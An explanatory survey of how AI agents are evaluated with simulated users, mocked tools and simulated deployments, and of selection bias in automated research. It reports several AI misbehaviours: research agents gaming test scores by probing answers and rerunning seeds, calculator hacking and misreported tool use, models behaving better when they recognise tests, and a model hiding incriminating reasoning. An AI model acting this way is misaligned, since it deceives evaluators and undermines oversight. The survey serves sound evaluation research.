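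To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers first ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The simulation underestimated the agent's success with people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderate ones. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks where the simulated success rate was 60%.

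| | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | *Lost in Simulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks compared with people | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only |
| Success with people in the United States | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

The two studies are compatible, because simulated success can be too high on average but too low on some tasks. Both found higher success with simulators than with people, one for most simulators and the other for its main simulator overall. The researchers selected the hardest of the 18 tasks for having 0% simulated success, so people could only match or exceed it. Some of these tasks may have failed every time by chance, since a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. The overall simulated figure of 50.0% also results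 from the selection, because it is the average of the six levels. Its difference of 4.8 points from the human figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much simulators inflate success in general.

A simulator's mistakes can also make an agent fail. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, reports that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the original shop conversations, including critical errors in 12%. Giving the simulated customer a mock phone, so that it could check the phone's state instead of inventing it, reduced these rates to 16% and 6% in a new set of phone-support tasks.

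Other mistakes by simulated users inflate the agent's success rate. In *ARGUS* (2026), some simulated users reached the correct final state through shortcuts that broke their instructions. With the worst combination of simulator and language model, 64.7% of flawed conversations still counted as successes.

Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. It attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only simulated failures might improve the agent's use of tools when real customers needed clearer guidance.

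### Whom the simulated customer represents

The simulated customer was a better substitute for some people than for others. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and the calibration error was 11.7 percentage points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time and the calibration error was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points for people in India and 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English.

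The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But they recruited only White speakers of the first dialect and only Black speakers of the second, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

Adjusting the simulator for one group can make it worse for another. Telling the simulated customer to use fewer polite words lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. A test with a single simulated customer produces one success rate, which can't be right for all groups if their experiences with the agent differ.

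### Testing the simulators

A simulated user can sound human and still give the wrong results. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulation methods using 483 human τ-bench conversations. The methods that best imitated people's behaviour weren't always the best at reproducing the agent's successes and failures with real users.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether existing evaluation methods would detect a bad simulator. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent to make things such as websites and games, and had a simulator replay each user with a new agent. They then introduced ten faults, one at a time, such as changing the user's goal, ending the session early or approving broken work. A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one scored the faulty replays reliably lower.

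Of three earlier sets of measures, two detected six of the faults and one detected five. The conversational part of the similarity index described above detected none. All four missed favouritism, in which the simulated user excused a chosen agent's errors and praised it more warmly. Favouritism is especially serious for a benchmark because it can change which agent wins, and it is hard to see in a single conversation because warm praise can look natural.

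The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed those measures with these gaps in mind. To detect favouritism, they compared the simulator's ranking of agents with a separate ranking based on real users. Agreement fell by 0.04 when they added favouritism. It fell by 0.03 on a similar earlier measure, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The new measure was much better at separating sets of fair conversations from sets in which every replay of the chosen agent was biased, but it did little better than guessing when only a tenth of those replays were biased.

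Ratings can also be unreliable when no fault has been planted. In one replay, a simulated user asked for a video channel's logo and banner, received both image files and called the result "perfect". When another agent gave the same simulated user only prompts to paste into an image generator, it called that result "perfect" too.

### A reward model in place of human judges

An older design simulates only the judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes too far, the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes, and its answers get worse even as their scores rise. Measuring this effect requires a huge number of human judgements.

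Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then selected answers that a smaller model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked the results with the gold model. Because they had defined the gold score as the true quality of an answer, they could measure true quality as often as they wanted.

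In the simplest version, a language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks its favourite. The gold score R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for 10 answers, 1.25 for 1,000 and 1.16 for 60,000. Beyond a certain point, choosing from more answers lowers the gold score. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

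The design assumes that the smaller models' judgements differ from the gold model's in the same way that they would differ from people's. Gao and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because reward models tend to resemble one another. If the gold model and the smaller model both overrate long answers, for instance, the gold score will keep rising after people start to like the answers less, and the experiment will understate the problem. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and what they want. It is good evidence for the rise and fall, which other researchers had often seen in practice, but a developer can't use it to work out how many answers would be too many for human judges.

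### What simulators are good for

Simulated users make tests cheap to repeat. A shop task in τ-bench originally cost about $0.61 to run, including the agent and the simulated customer, so Yao and colleagues could run the same task many times to see whether the agent was consistent. GPT-4o solved over 60% of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%. Measuring this with people would require eight customers per task, and differences between them would affect the result.

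Simulators can also compare many agents under similar conditions. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing. They gave a simulator a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and style, and had a language model rate the assistants in the simulated conversations. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, up from 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation. But the profiles came from the human conversations, so a developer has to pay for those conversations first and saves money only when testing further assistants.

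Simulators that inflate success rates may still rank agents correctly. Both τ-bench studies paired people with only one agent, so they show that simulators get an agent's success rate wrong, but they don't test whether simulators rank agents correctly.

Zhou and colleagues tested rankings more directly, with six simulators and nine agents. The SimulatorArena method agreed best with the ranking from real users, with a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.67. It ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, a decision accuracy of about 83%. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and usefulness reached only 0.44, or about 26 pairs. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the same language model interpreted the reactions of the real and simulated users, and any bias it had would affect both rankings.

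Simulated users are accurate enough for discarding weak agents, but not for choosing between two close ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking holds.

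## Simulated tools and rehearsed deployments

An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a database, send a message or run code. A mocked tool accepts the same calls as the real one and returns a reply, but isn't connected to the real service. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, mocked 281 customer-support tools. Testing on the live tools would risk real customers' data, and those tools also limit the number of calls and often have no separate test environment.

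### What a mocked tool leaves out

Suppose an agent books meeting rooms through a calendar. The simplest mock returns a fixed reply, such as "Booking confirmed", to every call, so the agent never has to deal with the complications of a real calendar. The real calendar has hidden state, so the room may already be taken, and it returns an error if the agent gives a wrong user ID. It can also be slow, and the agent may resend the request and book the room twice. A booking also has side effects, such as an email to everyone invited.

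More elaborate mocks restore some of these features.

| Kind of mock | How it produces a reply | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Returns the same text every time | State, errors, delays and side effects |
| Hand-written program | Reads and changes a small database | Errors, delays and side effects that its author didn't write in |
| Language model | Invents a plausible reply from the call and the conversation | The true state of the service, delays and real side effects |

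The shop and airline tools in τ-bench are hand-written programs, so an order the agent cancels stays cancelled. *Gecko* (2026) notes that such tools are precise for the tasks they were designed for but hard to extend to others.

A language model can imitate almost any tool without new code. In *PhGPO* (2026), the simulator receives the tool's name, the details of the call, the user's request and some recent calls, and writes a short reply in the style of the real tool. The reply can look right and still be false. For example, if the agent asks whether a room is free, the simulator has to make up an answer because it has no calendar to check.

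*ParaAgent* (2026) fine-tunes its simulator on 241,949 recorded requests and replies, and adds rate limits and network failures. This gives the agent practice with errors, but the researcher decides how often they occur. If the real service fails more often, the agent's success rate in the simulation will probably be higher than its success rate on the real service.

### How many of ToolEmu's failures were realistic

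ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind for safety testing. GPT-4 played the tools, and a language model judged whether the agent had done something risky. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu covered 311 tools in 144 test cases. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real isolated environment.

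Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged could really happen and that the other 31.2% were unrealistic. Li and colleagues call the 31.2% a false positive rate, but it does not measure how often ToolEmu wrongly flagged safe behaviour. Neither figure measures how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

In ToolEmu's tests, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. If 68.8% of those failures were realistic, the corrected rate would be about 16%, but failures that ToolEmu missed could raise it. ToolEmu's flags are therefore more useful to a developer as a list of problems to investigate than as an estimate of how often an agent fails.

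Across 40 agent-safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues found consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour in more realistic environments when the risks were similar. The benchmarks also differed in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not be the cause. Only one of the 40 used live systems.

### Checking simulated tools against real ones

A more direct check is to send the same call to the simulated tool and the real one. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 personal applications and did this check for one of them, Lark, an office application with chat and calendars.

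The researchers first called the real tools through test accounts. Some calls were valid, while others had deliberate mistakes, such as missing fields or numbers outside the allowed range. A language model then used the recorded replies to write a program that imitates each tool and tracks changes. For comparison, the researchers also made a simulator from the tools' documentation alone.

They tested both simulators on 50 real interactions with Lark, half of which had succeeded and half failed. Before each comparison, they recreated the state the real tool had been in, so that a simulator wouldn't fail merely because a user or meeting was missing from its data.

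| Simulator built from | Real successes reproduced | Real failures reproduced | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the documentation was little help. It often omits restrictions and error messages that an agent encounters in practice, and the simulator based on it also added restrictions that the real tools didn't have.

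94% agreement is good for a single call, but ten independent calls would all match only 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of the time. With only 50 interactions, the true agreement could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%. The check covered one application and compared tool replies, so it doesn't show how closely agents' scores in the simulation would match their scores on the real Lark.

### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

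Realistic tools are only part of a realistic test, because the requests also need to resemble what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the requests from real ChatGPT conversations. Their method, which they developed at OpenAI, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
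2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model to count each known kind of misbehaviour. Fix the grading instructions and record the rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The method simulates only the new model's reply. The user's messages are real, although the user wrote them to the older model. The method doesn't include the user's reaction to the new reply, but simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

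The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and invented tool results. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed their conversations to be used. The forecasts therefore apply to only some ChatGPT conversations.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a forecast before release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecast about six weeks later. The final forecast therefore came after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

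### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content over three changes of model, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

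The simulation did better than the difficult prompts, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Part of the gap comes from extremist content, which no model produced on the difficult prompts. That test therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss all three times. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. A developer also can't know in advance which changes will be large. Across all 27 comparisons, whatever the size of the change, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

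The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratio. A typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15.

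Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which raises the correlation, as differences in difficulty between benchmarks do. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gives a logarithmic correlation of 0.88, while reusing GPT-5.2's published rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

In their preregistered test, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation beat this forecast of no change for GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The simulation did beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat that result as confirmatory. The forecast they registered before release didn't reliably beat either alternative.

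The simulation was most useful where behaviour changed. Its predictions were closer to the real rates than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. For example, GPT-5.2 misrepresented its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, so a forecast of no change would have been 65 for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 198, and the real rate was 207.

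### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 was much closer.

The preregistered score penalises such a miss heavily. For a rare behaviour, the average penalty per reply is approximately

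p − q ln p

where p is the forecast rate, q is the observed rate, and a lower penalty is better. With q = 0.000352, the penalty is about 0.00388 for the simulation's forecast of 0.000017 and 0.00332 for the no-change forecast of 0.00011. This miss accounts for most of the simulation's overall deficit, but the simulation would still be slightly behind without it.

The method was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search would have found it in a simulation before that release. The researchers know of no other new kind of misbehaviour in these releases, so this is limited evidence that the search would find others.

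### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own conversations. Write F for the original forecast, S for the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and R for the real rate. Then

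R/F = (S/F) × (R/S)

S/F is the error from changed conversations, because S and F come from the same model in the same simulated environment. R/S is the error from the environment, because R and S come from the same model on the same kind of conversations.

In an invented example, the forecast F is 10 per 100,000, the simulated rate S is 15 and the real rate R is 60. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 4, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 6. The two errors can partly cancel. If S is 5 and R is 15, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5, even though the environment made the simulated rate a third of the real rate.

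The environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the calculator-hacking error. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulation software and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since addressed this difference.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can make a similar check by running the current model on its own past conversations, because the developer already knows that model's real rates. The simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, when the real rate was 56.0. It then predicted 36.5 for GPT-5.4. If we assume the simulation underestimates both models by the same ratio, the corrected forecast is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. This correction fails if the new model behaves differently in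 a way the environment handles badly, for example by using a poorly simulated tool more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, uses this kind of comparison. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. OpenAI compared the simulated GPT-5.6 with the simulated GPT-5.5 so that shared errors would largely cancel. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

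Errors caused by changes in conversations over time are harder to remove through engineering. Rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Researchers outside OpenAI could therefore use public data to make rough forecasts.

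Simulated deployments are unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

### Simulating tools for a coding agent

Coding agents make the environment much harder to reproduce, because one task can involve hundreds of calls that read or change files and other systems. An unreleased model with access to the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

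They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the actual result.

To test realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 acted as a discriminator. It saw the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no extra help. When the simulator had all four kinds of help, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

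But a simulation can look real and still predict badly. Suppose a real tool fails in 5% of sessions, the simulated tool never fails, and the agent misbehaves only after a failure. The discriminator can recognise the real session in the 5% of pairs with a failure and has to guess in the rest. It is right in 5% + 95%/2 = 52.5% of cases, so the simulation looks almost perfect even though it predicts no misbehaviour.

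The example is invented, but Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the discriminator picked the real session 52.5% of the time, the same figure as in the example. That score can't rule out the same fault in OpenAI's simulator, though it doesn't show that the simulator had it. The score also depends on how good the discriminator is, and a model may overlook differences that affect an agent.

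Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better test of prediction. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the simulated rates were close to the real ones. This is encouraging, but the simulator could consult sessions in which GPT-5.4 had made similar choices. A new model may make different tool calls, and the original session then gives the simulator less relevant information.

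### When a model recognises the test

The model can also detect from an unrealistic environment that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its good behaviour may not transfer to real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.12%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in real use is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 1.9%, which is 16 times the measured rate.

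To see how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests. Obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise tests when asked, but it may not always have done so while working. The researchers therefore also examined its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored in 62% to 76% of cases in traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. A model that read this reasoning judged that such thoughts affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations. Changing only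 the clues that it was being tested, then measuring whether its behaviour changed, would provide stronger evidence.

Using real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested, but measuring how often it still notices depends on the model revealing its thoughts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The fact that such a model rarely mentions being tested is therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed.

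## Selecting the best method on a prototype, then testing it on a production model

Researchers often use a prototype to try many methods and keep one. A team might test 100 training methods on a small model, then run only the highest scorer on its production model. AI agents have made such searches much easier, because they can propose, train and score new methods for days. But the highest score in a large set tends to overstate how well that method works, even if every score is a fair measurement, because a method that scored well by luck is more likely to come first.

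### The parts of a measured gain

Suppose that a method's measured gain on the prototype is

G = s + p + n

The shared part, s, is the gain that the method would also produce on the target. The peculiar part, p, is a real gain that exists only on the prototype, for example because the method suits one dataset. The rest, n, is noise from the random seed and the limited number of test questions. Assume that across all the methods a team might try, the three parts vary independently around zero, in bell curves with variances σs², σp² and σn². The expected gain on the target is then

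E[s | G] = G × σs² / (σs² + σp² + σn²)

The fraction is the proportion of the variance in measured gains that comes from the shared part. If the three variances are equal, it is one third, so a method that gains 12 points on the prototype should gain about 4 on the target.

Repeating the experiment with new seeds and new test questions reduces the noise but not the peculiar part, which is a real effect on the prototype. With equal variances, averaging four runs of each method raises the fraction from 0.33 to 0.44, and unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.5.

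The number of methods doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the size of the winning G. The best of 100 useless variants will appear, on average, to gain about 2.5 standard deviations of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a false improvement of about 5 points.

The formula also assumes that the average method has no effect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and found that after the first round only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were improvements. If the average effect is μ (mu), the expected target gain is μ plus the same fraction of G − μ. With μ = −3 and equal variances, the 12-point gain shrinks to −3 + 15/3 = 2 points.

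A team that has tested several past methods at both sizes can estimate the fraction by plotting the gains on the target against the gains on the prototype and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line is the estimate. Under this model, it is right on average even if the team only ran methods on the target that had scored well on the prototype.

### How much selection inflates real results

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each round and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the versions on 600 questions that the model didn't use to choose between them. When the model used the same 16 questions to choose in every round, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those 16 questions than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

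The noise in such a comparison comes only from questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a fraction q of the N questions, the standard deviation of the measured difference is about √(q/N). When q is 10%, the standard deviation is 7.9 percentage points with 16 questions and 2.0 with 256.

The effect can be much smaller. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares choosing a model by its score on the test data with choosing it by its score on separate validation data, across 58 classification datasets. Choosing on the test data raised the reported accuracy by only 0.11 points with 2 candidates and 0.27 points with 80. The candidates all answered the same test questions, so an easy set of questions raised all their scores without giving any of them an advantage.

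Testing the winner on new questions corrects for the luck that helped it get selected. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, the estimated gain was right on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But new questions from the same dataset don't remove the part of the gain that is specific to the prototype setup.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent found that mixup, which trains an image classifier on blends of pictures, made a small model 0.68 points worse on a benchmark with 10 classes. But mixup improved a model about four times larger by 0.77 points on a benchmark with 100 classes. The agent had carried its old settings over to the larger model and rechecked them only after a person prompted it.

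A long search can also reach a point where any further gains are specific to the setting where the search is run. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), agents fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model. In later rounds, some of their changes raised the internal test score to record highs without improving the external score they were meant to raise.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the results of an automated search for methods of weak-to-strong supervision, in which the best method achieved a nearly perfect result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, introduced the problem. People may one day have to supervise AI models whose work is too complex for them to judge reliably. To simulate this, researchers have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model, or teacher, labels examples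 with some mistakes, and the strong model, or student, trains on those labels. The question is how far the student can surpass its teacher.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. Dividing by the 20-point gap magnifies noise, so a 1-point error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05.

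*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on the April study, reports experiments with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and a student of 4 billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). The task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

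The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so in effect they selected their methods on the test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also worked out some correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, but the 0.97 is probably still somewhat too high. The agents also had far more attempts than the two researchers, which can exaggerate an advantage, as an undertuned baseline can.

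But luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23, because the best method also worked on new tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that this method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47, about twice the human baseline, at judging computer code. Another method from the agents reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's judgments before any training, which were much poorer for code. The researchers tuned the settings for each new task, so these results show that the best method can work elsewhere after some adjustment.

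### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with a different set of chat preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tried the agents' "most effective method". In the technical post, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. Another method in the same post scored 0.93, and the highest score in the search was 0.97. The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, combined the two accounts and attributed the 0.5-point gain to the best method.

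The technical post is more specific, so it is probably right. If so, the production test did not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on Sonnet 4. It also tested a different method from the one that did so well in mathematics.

EM Posterior tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Record how strongly it prefers one.
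2. Estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, using signs such as its confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. Combine the two into a probability that each reply is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to improve the estimates. Do this twice.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the method failed on Sonnet 4 because the model's preferences in step 1 were too weak. A strong model that is nearly undecided corrects almost none of the teacher's labels. For example, suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and picks reply A. If the strong model initially gives A a 10% chance of being better, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of A from 70% to 21%, and the label changes to B. If the strong model initially gives A a 45% chance, the probability falls only to 66%, and the label stays A.

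The researchers suspect that the preferences were weak because of how they asked. They had Sonnet 4 answer with a single token, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first. This is plausible, since they observed the weak preferences and the method clearly depends on strong ones, but they proposed it after seeing the result and haven't tested it. Even if they are right, the method didn't transfer as it stood, because it needed the strong preferences found in the prototype, and the production setup lacked them. A better scoring format might restore them.

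A single null result is also weak evidence that a method has no effect. The technical post doesn't give the size of the noise, but suppose the standard error was 1 point. The 95% confidence interval around a gain of 0.5 would then run from about −1.5 to 2.5 points, which includes both harm and a useful improvement. With the same standard error, a true gain of 2 points would miss statistical significance about half the time. We also can't compare the gain with the earlier 0.78, because the post reports the gain in points without the teacher's accuracy or the ceiling.

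The result rules out a large, automatic improvement from this method in the configurations the researchers tried, but it is much weaker evidence about the agents' other methods. Anthropic concludes more broadly that its agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they work with. The method that failed on code also supports this conclusion, but two cases are too few to show how often the agents do this.

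### Fixing ten alignment failures

A later study from Anthropic's research fellowship had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users, flattering their mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on one kind at a time, using open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

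For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks together. A method's result on one benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 43%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting a single benchmark.

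The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret for each failure. The top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. For each failure, the researchers then chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the secret benchmark. They tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge model scores the conversations. They also applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement on the secret benchmark held on the larger models, and the Petri scores were better than the untrained model's for almost every failure.

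This is good evidence that the methods help beyond the original benchmarks, but weaker evidence of how much they help and how they rank. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks used in the search. In the Petri audit, where scores run from 1 (safest) to 10, the same method lowered the deception score from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to 1. A mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the difference between the two was within the noise. For prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the top-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, and a mid-ranked method lowered it to 2.5. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether methods ranked above the middle generally do no better in the audit than mid-ranked ones.

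Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best benchmark scores are biased upward, because each is the highest of about 150. Some agents deliberately exploited this bias. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* show the same behaviour. One agent decided that a hidden test was mostly noise and submitted near-identical versions more than ten times in a row.

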